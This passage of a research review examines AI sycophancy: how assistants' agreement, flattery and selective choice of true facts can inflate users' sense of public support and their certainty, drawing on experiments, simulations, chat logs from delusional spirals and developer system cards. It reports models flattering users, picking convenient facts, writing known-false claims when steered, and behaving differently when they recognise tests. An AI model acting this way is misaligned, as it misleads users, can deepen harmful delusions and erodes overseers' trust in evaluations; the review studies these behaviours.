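However, Nguyen and colleagues asked their questions without revealing any opinion of their own. Nora has told the assistant what she thinks, so its reply mixes whatever the model has absorbed about public opinion with her own opinion, and she can't tell the two apart. The study also compared the models with 2,046 people who had each rated some of the same statements, but none of these people chatted with a model as part of the study, so it doesn't show whether users actually read an assistant's agreement in this way.

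An assistant can also comment directly on what other people think. If Nora complains about coins and the assistant replies that many people feel this way, that may well be true. In a country of 50 million adults, 10% support for abolishing cash amounts to 5 million people. But the reply doesn't include the percentage, so Nora can imagine any figure.

It is unclear how seriously users would take such a remark. Among the neo-Nazis in Wojcieszak's survey, those who followed more liberal news gave lower estimates of public support, but having acquaintances with different politics made no significant difference. She suggests that a national news report about public opinion is harder to dismiss than an acquaintance. An assistant's general statements about what people think might have some of the same authority. But the German participants distrusted likes and seem to have resisted a sign of popularity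 that looked too convenient, so users might also doubt an assistant's statements.

Finally, talking to the assistant may replace conversations with people who disagree. Nora's estimate under the urn formula was 17% when she knew the opinions of 20 random adults, two of whom agreed with her. Suppose she now discusses cash mostly with the assistant and hears from only five people, all of whom disagree. With her own view included, the formula gives 2/8, or 25%. Her estimate is 8 points higher, even though she gives the assistant's agreement no weight.

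Some evidence suggests that encountering opposing views reduces people's tendency to overestimate how many others agree with them. Luzsa and Mayr cite a 2002 study by Bauman and Geher, in which people who received balanced material on an issue showed a smaller false consensus effect than people who received none. Wojcieszak, in earlier work with Price, found that Americans with strong opinions projected them less onto the public if they met disagreement in discussions. But disagreement from acquaintances didn't seem to improve the estimates of the neo-Nazis she studied. She thinks they may have dismissed what those acquaintances told them. If so, replacing the acquaintances with an agreeable assistant would make little difference to such users' estimates.

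An assistant could also lower a user's estimate of how many people share their views, by replacing time spent with people who agree. If it takes up evenings that Nora used to spend on her payment technology forum, where 60% of members agree with her, she will hear less human agreement than before.

### Three agents in a group chat

One assistant might influence users more if it appeared as several. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States chat with three AI agents at once, all running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each person discussed one question of fact and one of values over four rounds, and repeatedly reported their opinion and their confidence in it. All three agents disagreed with some participants throughout. For others, two agents supported the participant and one dissented.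 In a third version, the two supporters began siding with the dissenter, one in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions the fastest and the most. On questions of values, which are closer to Nora's, the differences were smaller and less consistent. By the middle of the chat, people facing three opponents had also gained more confidence on the factual questions than people with two supporters.

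The experiment shows that several voices from one model can exert something like group pressure, at least on factual matters. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, since no version had all three agents agree with the participant. Lee and Lee measured participants' opinions and confidence, but not how many other people participants thought agreed with them. Some participants with two supporting agents dismissed them as "yes-men" and treated the dissenting agent as more independent.

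### What agreement is worth as evidence

The participants who distrusted the yes-men had good reason to. If an assistant agrees with nearly everyone, its agreement is almost no evidence of how common a view is, and a user who understood this would hardly change her estimate of how many people share her view.

Suppose Nora thinks that her view is either common, with 60% of adults holding it, or rare, with 10%. She gives a 20% chance to its being common. Her best estimate of public support is then 20% (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10), the same as her original guess. Suppose also that the assistant agrees with 90% of users who express a common view and 80% of users who express a rare one. These are invented figures, and how often real assistants agree is a matter for measurement. After the assistant agrees with her, the probability that her view is common should be:

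(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 22%

Her estimate of public support should rise from 20% to 21%. Agreement from a randomly chosen adult would be far better evidence, because such a person is six times as likely to agree with her if the view is common (60%) as if it is rare (10%). That agreement would raise the probability that the view is common from 20% to 60%, and her estimate of support to 40%.

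Now suppose Nora wrongly believes that the assistant agrees with only 30% of the users who express a rare view. The same calculation gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, and her estimate of public support rises to 31%. Her reasoning about public opinion is sound, and the extra 10 points come entirely from underestimating how often the assistant agrees with rare views.

Nora could easily make this mistake. She sees her own conversations and almost never anyone else's, so she doesn't know how the assistant treats people who want to keep cash. She may also have seen it correct her on dates or sums, and concluded that it tells her when it disagrees. And it gives reasons for agreeing, so it appears to have assessed her view.

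She could make things worse by counting the same agreement repeatedly. If she raises the subject on five evenings and treats each reply as a separate opinion, the 43% becomes 98%. Even with the correct figure of 80%, five replies would take her to 31% instead of 22%. But a model that agreed with her on Monday will very probably agree on Tuesday, so the later replies should add almost no evidence.

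An objection would be more informative than agreement. With the correct figures, the assistant objects to 10% of common views and 20% of rare ones, so a single objection should lower the probability that her view is common from 20% to 11%. Agreement should raise it by only 2 points, but the assistant will seldom object.

If Nora learned that the assistant had also agreed with her brother about keeping cash, she could correct her mistake about how easily it agrees, but that might not undo the effect of familiarity. The students who saw three copies of one email knew it came from one person, and they still gave higher estimates.

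## How much assistants agree, and with which views

Nora's calculation used invented rates of agreement, 90% for common views and 80% for rare ones. Measured rates depend heavily on the subject. One model usually agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, but hardly ever that the Earth is flat. Assistants may therefore agree with some fringe views and contradict others.

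### Why assistants agree

Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of their replies. Raters compare answers to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If raters prefer answers that take their side, the model becomes more agreeable, even if the developers didn't intend it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite earlier evidence that raters sometimes favour answers that agree with them but are no more truthful than the alternatives.

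Their own experiment found a similar preference. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with either the default version of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, or a version with extra instructions. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 4.41 with the default and 3.76 with a version told to put accuracy before agreement. Trust also fell, from 4.26 to 3.73. Two versions told to be sycophantic did not score significantly better than the default, perhaps because the default was already agreeable enough for most people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that users prefer sycophantic models, and they warn that this gives developers little incentive to change them.

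In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. In a statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company explained that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. It promised to steer the model away from sycophancy by changing its training and its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

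More recent reports describe some improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published in September, describes that model as less sycophantic overall than its predecessors.

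The September result comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which one AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the replies. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so they don't show how often Mythos 5.1 would agree with Nora. The company defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a polite reply that only gave Nora more arguments against cash might not count.

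The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of its models' internal activity during these sessions. In 35% of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the analysis found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, released on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so we can't tell whether the sycophancy scores are too favourable.

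OpenAI's reports are hard to compare with these. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven safety points on subjects such as cyberattacks and monitoring, but not sycophancy. OpenAI does report that the model is less likely to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. Most users will welcome that, but a caveat about power cuts that Nora finds excessive might be a fair adviser's main objection.

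### Comparing assistants with people

Cheng and colleagues measured excessive agreement by comparing assistants' replies with people's, using three collections of messages. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

| What the user wrote | Number of messages | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by the models |
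|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts by people whom the forum judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | no figure | 47% |

The 49% seems to mean percentage points. Cheng and colleagues report a rate 48% higher for the models than for people on requests for advice. They describe this as the difference from a human rate of 39%, which implies a rate of about 87% for the models.

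These rates include only replies that clearly affirmed the user's action or clearly did not. For a typical model, that left about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. If 87% of those replies affirmed the user, the model clearly affirmed the user in only about a quarter of all its replies to such requests. The models usually didn't take a side, but when they did, they sided with the user far more often than people did.

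The Reddit posts come closest to a test of minority views. They are from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose authors had lost the vote, so an author who still felt in the right held a minority view among the readers. The models took the author's side about half the time. The human rate is 0% only because the researchers chose the posts this way. Individual readers surely sided with some of these authors, so the gap between a model and one ordinary adviser would be smaller than 51 points.

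The study covers actions people took or were considering, not their beliefs about public questions. Cheng and colleagues also point out that an assistant can validate a user while rejecting what the user says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the statement but flatters the person. A test that counts only agreement with statements would miss this.

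### Stating both sides

Researchers can also do without human judges by stating a view to the assistant in one conversation and the opposite view in another, then checking whether it agrees with both. An assistant that agrees with Nora may lean towards abolishing cash anyway, but if it also agrees with her brother, it is probably agreeing with whatever the user says.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model from Meta, would agree with opposing views on 25 topics. The model accepted both sides of seven topics, with an average agreement rate of 93%. Five of these topics were matters of taste, such as tea versus coffee and summer versus winter. The other two were classical music and a popular belief about sugar. The model also agreed with one view of the ethics of zoos 73% of the time and with the opposite view 87%,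 so this behaviour isn't limited to trivial preferences.

On six topics with a clear scientific answer, the model agreed with the false statement less than 6% of the time. These statements included claims that the Earth is flat, vaccines cause autism and the moon landing wasn't real. The rate was this low even though Buchan's prompt encouraged agreement by telling the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to share a genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis.

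Some topics fell in between. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite view about as often, so it was apparently expressing a stable preference for books rather than being sycophantic. An assistant might likewise have a stable preference for keeping cash, in which case Nora would get some pushback.

Buchan also tried to make the model less sycophantic by altering its internal activity as it wrote. The model's agreement fell by 89% on topics where it had accepted both sides, but its agreement with users' true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. Other methods may reduce sycophancy with less effect on agreement with true statements.

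Naveed and Fain tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They used questions on philosophy, language technology and politics, each with two possible answers, and told the model which answer the user favoured. The default version chose the user's answer between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, depending on the subject. A model that ignored the user would match the user's answer about half the time by chance. To see what these figures mean, suppose that a model adopts the user's view on a fraction f of the questions and ignores it on the rest:

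agreement = f + (1 − f) / 2

Agreement of 71.7% then corresponds to an f of 43%, and agreement of 79.9% to an f of 60%. The default model behaved roughly as if it adopted the user's view on half of the questions. On language technology, the version told to prioritise accuracy agreed 54.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the default. Its f is only about 10%, so the instruction removes much of the sycophancy. But most of the regular users in Enock and Margetts's survey had not changed the tone settings.

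GPT-5.4-mini was less accommodating when it had to judge who was to blame. Naveed and Fain gave it 1,591 pairs of stories from the same Reddit forum, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. The default version cleared both narrators of blame in 24.6% of pairs. Most of these verdicts may not be sycophancy, because the version told to prioritise accuracy did the same in 19.4% of pairs, and in some conflicts nobody is at fault. In other tests of advice and everyday assumptions, however, the default version validated the user in 78% of its replies and accepted the user's framing unchallenged in about half. An assistant can evidently judge fairly independently while keeping a consistently supportive tone. The effect on Nora's estimate may depend on whether she mistakes a friendly tone for agreement.

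### Which fringe views meet resistance

People who think the moon landings were fake can expect an assistant to contradict them, at least at first. Policy opinions like Nora's are different because no fact settles them, and moral positions seem to fall in between. The premise that assistants rarely contradict fringe views is therefore doubtful for well-known false claims but more plausible for unusual values and proposals.

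The evidence for those is still indirect. Naveed and Fain don't break down their results by how many people hold each view, so they can't show whether the model would be as accommodating to someone in a 10% minority as to someone in the majority. Training text probably contains more objections to a rare proposal than to a popular one, which might make a model less willing to support it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is slightly more even-handed on political prompts than the previous Opus. That is encouraging, but an assistant could also be even-handed by warmly agreeing with both Nora and her brother.

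An assistant's resistance to conspiracy claims also depends on its instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to write things it had identified as false when a system prompt steered it that way, such as claims that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that these claims were false but judged the request low in harm. Someone building a chatbot for a conspiracy forum could write such a system prompt, though the finding doesn't describe how an assistant behaves by default.

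Even when an assistant contradicts a claim, it may not correct the user's estimate of how many people believe it. For example, an assistant can explain at length that the Sandy Hook shooting happened but not mention how few people deny it.

An assistant that is firm about facts and accommodating about opinions might mislead Nora more than one that agreed with everything. Suppose she has seen it reject false claims about vaccines and the moon, and assumes that it would reject a rare opinion just as readily. Buchan's model agreed with true statements about 96% of the time and with false ones at most 6% of the time. If Nora applies these rates to common and rare opinions, and again starts with a 20% chance that her view is common, its agreement raises that chance to:

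(0.2 × 0.96) / (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.06) = 0.192 / 0.240 = 80%

Her estimate of public support then rises from 20% to 50% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10). But if the assistant agrees equally often with both sides about cash, as it does about tea and coffee, her estimate should stay at 20%. These figures only illustrate how large the mistake could be, because hardly anyone would do this calculation and a true statement isn't necessarily popular.

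### Long conversations

Most of these tests consist of one message and one reply, but Nora talks to her assistant over several evenings. Naveed and Fain also tested longer exchanges, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged their model's answers to TruthfulQA questions and argued for a different answer. At the end, the default version was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the version told to prioritise accuracy. The two did about equally well on a separate general knowledge test without any pressure, so the gap probably reflects how easily each gave way. A user who argues back may therefore get more agreement on a false claim than Buchan's single-message tests suggest.

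An assistant can also shift its stated opinion toward the user's when it talks with real people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 people and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics. Some only read a statement against their view. The rest debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose them. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again and had the model rate its own position in light of the conversation.

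The ordinary chatbot changed its position by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale. People who debated with it moved by 0.87 points, which was not significantly more than the 0.75 points for those who had only read a statement. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended up closer together without swapping positions. The chatbot moved more in 89 of these, and the person moved more in 36.

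This is good evidence of drift but weaker evidence that assistants end up agreeing with their users. The chatbot started about 3.5 points away from the person, so a shift of 1.19 points generally took it towards neutral, not to the person's side. Some of that movement may also have been reasonable, since a fair opponent concedes good points. Because the chatbot had been told to disagree, it had much more room to move than an assistant that supported Nora from the start.

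An assistant may drift further toward users when it has more information about them. Another version of the chatbot, which was given each participant's age, education, occupation, general opinions and initial argument, moved by 1.48 points. In both versions, a change of position was most likely after people told personal stories. An assistant that remembers Nora's earlier conversations would have plenty of personal material. Participants noticed that the chatbot had moved closer to them but underestimated how far, and on average they rated its sycophancy slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

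The most extreme conversations on record come from people who became caught up in delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 such users. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed that other people admired the user in 3.6%.

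These figures don't describe typical users, because the logs came from people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or from their families. Many of these users belonged to a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, although the researchers still found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5. They used an AI model to label the messages, and it matched the majority of human raters on 78% of the 560 labels they checked. With that many errors, a figure as small as 3.6% is only a rough estimate.

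In the logs, assistants' resistance to false ideas sometimes failed badly. Nine of the 19 users discussed new pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. The chatbots may have gone along so easily because their training text contains many refutations of old false claims, such as the flat Earth, but none of a theory that a user has just invented. Conversations also tended to last longer after messages that ascribed great importance to the user. Such praise may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in an idea may receive more of it.

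But this kind of praise doesn't obviously make users think that many people agree with them. One chatbot told a user that ideas like his become intellectual property worth billions of dollars, which implies that few people have had the same idea. Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often told users they were unique. Users who believe this could underestimate how many people share their views, an error called false uniqueness.

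The claims of admiration seem closer to the hypothesis, but they are not quite about agreement. In one example, the chatbot predicted that the user would be interviewed, validated, eventually trusted and then heavily recruited. A person can believe such a prediction of future recognition while thinking that nobody agrees with them yet. Moore and colleagues labelled six kinds of sycophancy, but none was a claim that many other people already hold the user's view, so their analysis of the logs doesn't measure how often chatbots make that claim.

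## What agreement does to conviction

An assistant that takes Nora's side about cash may make her surer that she is right. Compliments could do this, but so could accurate information, if the assistant chooses which facts she hears. She can weigh those facts correctly and still end up too certain, because she is mistaken about how the assistant chose them.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

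Batista and Griffiths (2026) model this mechanism mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. She is considering several hypotheses and tells the assistant one of them, most likely one she finds probable. The assistant responds with an example. A fair assistant draws the example from the world, regardless of what she said, while a sycophantic one picks the sort of example she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true. She treats both kinds of example as fresh evidence about the world.

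Say Nora wonders whether small shops do better or worse after they stop taking cash, and is 70% sure that they do better. If she is right, 60% of the shops that made the change did better. If she is wrong, only 40% did. Each story about a shop that did better should therefore multiply her odds of being right by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each story about a shop that did worse should divide them by 1.5:

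new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

In fact she is wrong. Twenty stories from a fair assistant would typically include 8 successes and 12 failures, which would lower her odds from 2.33 (70 to 30) to 0.46, a probability of 32%. The sycophantic assistant chooses stories as if she were right, so she typically hears about 12 successes and 8 failures. Her odds rise to 11.8, a probability of 92%. Every story may be true, but the assistant's choice depends only on what she told it, so she would have reached 92% whether or not shops really do better.

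The effect doesn't show up in users' average confidence. Imagine 100 users who are all 70% sure, like Nora. In the model, 70 of them would tell the assistant that shops do better and 30 that shops do worse, so the chance that a user's first story is a success is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. A success raises a user's confidence from 70% to 78%, and a failure lowers it to 61%. The average afterwards is 0.54 × 78 + 0.46 × 61, which is still 70%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses, so the group as a whole learns nothing. But if the users keep hearing stories that fit what they first said, nearly all of them become almost certain, about 70 that shops do better and 30 that shops do worse.

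This happens as long as Nora assumes the stories are a fair sample, whether or not she is vain or wants to be right. If she knew how the assistant picked them, she would ignore them and stay at 70%.

Nora's own questions can have a similar effect even when the assistant isn't sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths cite Leung and Urminsky's finding that people often search for something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't correct for the slant in the results. If Nora asks how abolishing cash would prevent robberies, even a fair assistant will talk mostly about robberies.

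### A guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Wason introduced in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game and supplied a new sequence in the second and third rounds. In every round, players stated their rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

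| Sequences the players saw | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

If a player guessed "goes up by two", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, while one told to contradict it might show 2-8-14. In a fifth version, the chatbot was told to make players feel intelligent and correct, but had no instructions about the sequences. In that version, 11.8% of players found the rule.

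Players who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed every guess. They became slightly more confident, even though 94% of them were wrong. About 30% of the players who saw random sequences found the rule, five times the share among the default chatbot's players. The other 70% never found it, but they did come to doubt their guesses, which the default chatbot's players mostly did not.

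Some of the comparisons are uncertain. The difference in discovery between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance. Also, 16% of the players who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic in the ordinary sense. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to check it, and so offer a sequence that fits. This is a natural way to be helpful, but it misleads the player as much as sycophancy would. A bigger difficulty for Nora's case is that people have no emotional stake in the rule behind 2-4-6. Batista and Griffiths think firm political beliefs might be harder to shift, but they also suspect the effect could be stronger in politics, where developers have trained models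 to avoid giving offence.

### Long conversations with an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tried to explain how long chatbot conversations can leave people convinced of outlandish ideas. They simulated a user who starts out 50% sure of a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous. In each exchange she voices an opinion, and the surer she is of the claim, the more likely her opinion is to support it. The chatbot then looks up two facts, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it.

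When the assistant replies impartially, it reports one of the two facts at random, but when it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. She assumes that every reply is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 exchanges.

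With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. When every reply was sycophantic it happened half the time, because the replies contained no information about the world and only reinforced whichever opinion she had voiced early on. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level.

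Chandra and colleagues tried a chatbot that reported only true facts but chose the one that suited the user better. It misled fewer users than the chatbot that invented things, but still significantly more than an impartial one, because choosing between facts let it support false claims more often. Suppose the user has just voiced a false claim, and the chatbot has two facts to choose from, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Both point that way only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so in the other 64% of exchanges the chatbot has at least one true fact that supports her. An impartial chatbot would give her such a fact 40% of the time.

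Each fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, as in the shops example, so she needs to hear 12 more facts for the false claim than against it to go from 50% to 99% sure. If she kept voicing the claim, this lead would grow by 0.28 facts per exchange on average (0.64 − 0.36), and she would typically reach 99% after about 43 exchanges, even though every fact she heard was true. Users avoid this outcome when they happen to voice the opposite opinion often enough, because the chatbot then supports the truth 84% of the time. Someone who starts out 80% sure of a false claim is less likely to avoid it and needs a lead of only eight facts.

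Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to estimate how often from its replies. Far fewer of these users were misled, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still misled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, they noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the replies. They did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that told only truths than with one that invented facts, apparently because sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects which truths to tell.

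The risk that remains after a warning is small. If a user starts out 50% sure of a false claim and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. An unwarned user's risk can be as high as 50%. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

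So the alarming part of the result depends mostly on the simulated user's false belief that the chatbot is impartial, from which she reasons ideally. She also learns about the claim from no other source for 100 exchanges and counts every fact as new. Nora reads the news, argues with her brother, and would probably notice if the assistant told her about the same robbery twice, all of which should slow the growth of her conviction. But real people may be worse than the simulated user at acting on their suspicions. According to Chandra and colleagues, chat transcripts show that two men who spiralled into delusions, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and carried on regardless.

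### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested whether a short chat could strengthen opinions that real users had held for years. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control. The chatbot was instructed to affirm the user's perspective, instructed to question the user's beliefs, or given no instructions. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

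Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes slightly more extreme and certain, while disagreeable ones made them slightly less so. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 after an agreeable chat, and that extremity fell by 2.28 points after a disagreeable one.

A gain of that size would take Nora from 70% sure to 74%. If each point of conviction raised her estimate of public support by a fifth of a point, the invented rate used earlier, that estimate would rise by less than one point. One brief chat is much less exposure than months of evening chats, but nobody in these experiments talked for months, so we don't know whether the gains add up or level off.

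The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated the effect of supplying facts from the effect of validation. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated the participant or only disagreed. Among chatbots that supplied facts, the agreeable ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. Among those that supplied none, agreement made no difference to how extreme people's attitudes were, though validation made the conversations more enjoyable. The findings on attitudes fit the simulations, in which a truthful chatbot could mislead an ideal reasoner by picking convenient facts, even without praise.

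Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both models depend on people mistaking facts that all favor their own side for a fair sample, and people apparently do this, at least in a conversation about politics.

Most of these findings concern chatbots instructed to agree. GPT-4o without such instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers, and Iyer concludes that the default model was not sycophantic in this experiment. With only about 270 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Default assistants may even moderate their users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on 30 decisions, default advice made people's choices less polarised on average, though extra sycophancy weakened this effect.

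That is hard to reconcile with the guessing game, where the default chatbot was as bad as one that always confirmed. The subject may explain the difference, since gun control has two well-known sides that developers train their models to present, while a player's private theory about 2-4-6 has no established opposition. Abolishing cash is somewhere in between, and an opinion rarer than Nora's would be closer to the guessing game.

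### Personal conflicts

Assistants' default behaviour looks more worrying when people ask who was right in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being in one of four conflicts, all based on Reddit posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the readers, then rated how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends, on scales from 1 to 7. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The agreeable model in that chat affirmed users about as often as ordinary commercial assistants do.

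People who got the affirming reply felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 in the live chats. They were less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.49 in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got an affirming one.

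All of these figures compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because they found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from agreeable chatbots raising people's confidence and how much from critical ones lowering it. Some participants in the live chats may have been right, in which case the critical model misled them.

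The effects are still much larger than those on political attitudes. A gap of 1.04 points is 17% of the range of a seven-point scale, while the gap in extremity between agreeable and disagreeable chatbots in Rathje's experiments was about 5 points out of 100. The two measures aren't the same, but a larger effect on personal disputes is plausible because people have heard the arguments about gun control many times and have had hardly any outside opinions on a recent row with a sister.

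In quarrels, the agreeable replies sided with the user and were also less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective. That perspective is probably the most important evidence in a private conflict, so leaving it out is a way of selecting facts. This may explain why the replies moved people so much, when validation without facts had no effect on extremity in the political conversations. Whether a reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt.

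In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, but it shifted their judgements no more than the supposed AI's reply did. Those who thought the adviser was objective responded more strongly to agreement, and participants often described the agreeable models as "fair" or "honest".

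### Assistants that argue back

The same technology can also make people less sure of a view, even one they hold firmly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A model condensed each answer into a statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The 2,193 people analyzed had all rated their statement at 50 or above, and the average was over 80. They then talked to an AI and rated the statement again.

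In the first of two experiments, GPT-4 tried to talk people out of the theory, and their belief in it fell by 10.9 points. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who had chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Among the people GPT-5.2 tried to dissuade, 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it. An earlier study by the same group found that the effect lasted at least two months.

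Costello and colleagues wanted to know which ingredient mattered, so in the first experiment they changed the dialogue one feature at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI gives much shorter replies | 13.8 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 points |
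| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only removing facts and reasoning made a clear difference. The experiment could detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points or more, so some of the other features may matter a little. When the AI was told only to inform, it dropped most of its friendly rapport, but the effect did not noticeably weaken. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

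These results and Rathje's both suggest that the facts a chatbot selects affect people's certainty much more than its friendliness does. People become surer when the facts support their view and less sure when the facts oppose it. Certainty also fell several times more here than it rose after agreeable chats. This may be partly because these people started near the top of the scale, with little room to become more certain. They were also hearing detailed counterarguments to claims that conflict with the evidence, such as the claim that the moon landings were fake. Nora, by contrast, could hear an equally good case for keeping cash and reasonably remain unconvinced.

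Costello's AI argued because the researchers instructed it to. A default assistant that rejects a false claim presumably supplies some of the same facts without being asked, and since a single good message can have a large effect, it may also lower conviction somewhat. If so, default assistants would lower conviction in well-known false claims but leave it unchanged, or raise it slightly, for rare opinions that no fact can settle. But people can avoid assistants that disagree with them. Participants in Rathje's experiments consistently preferred agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them.

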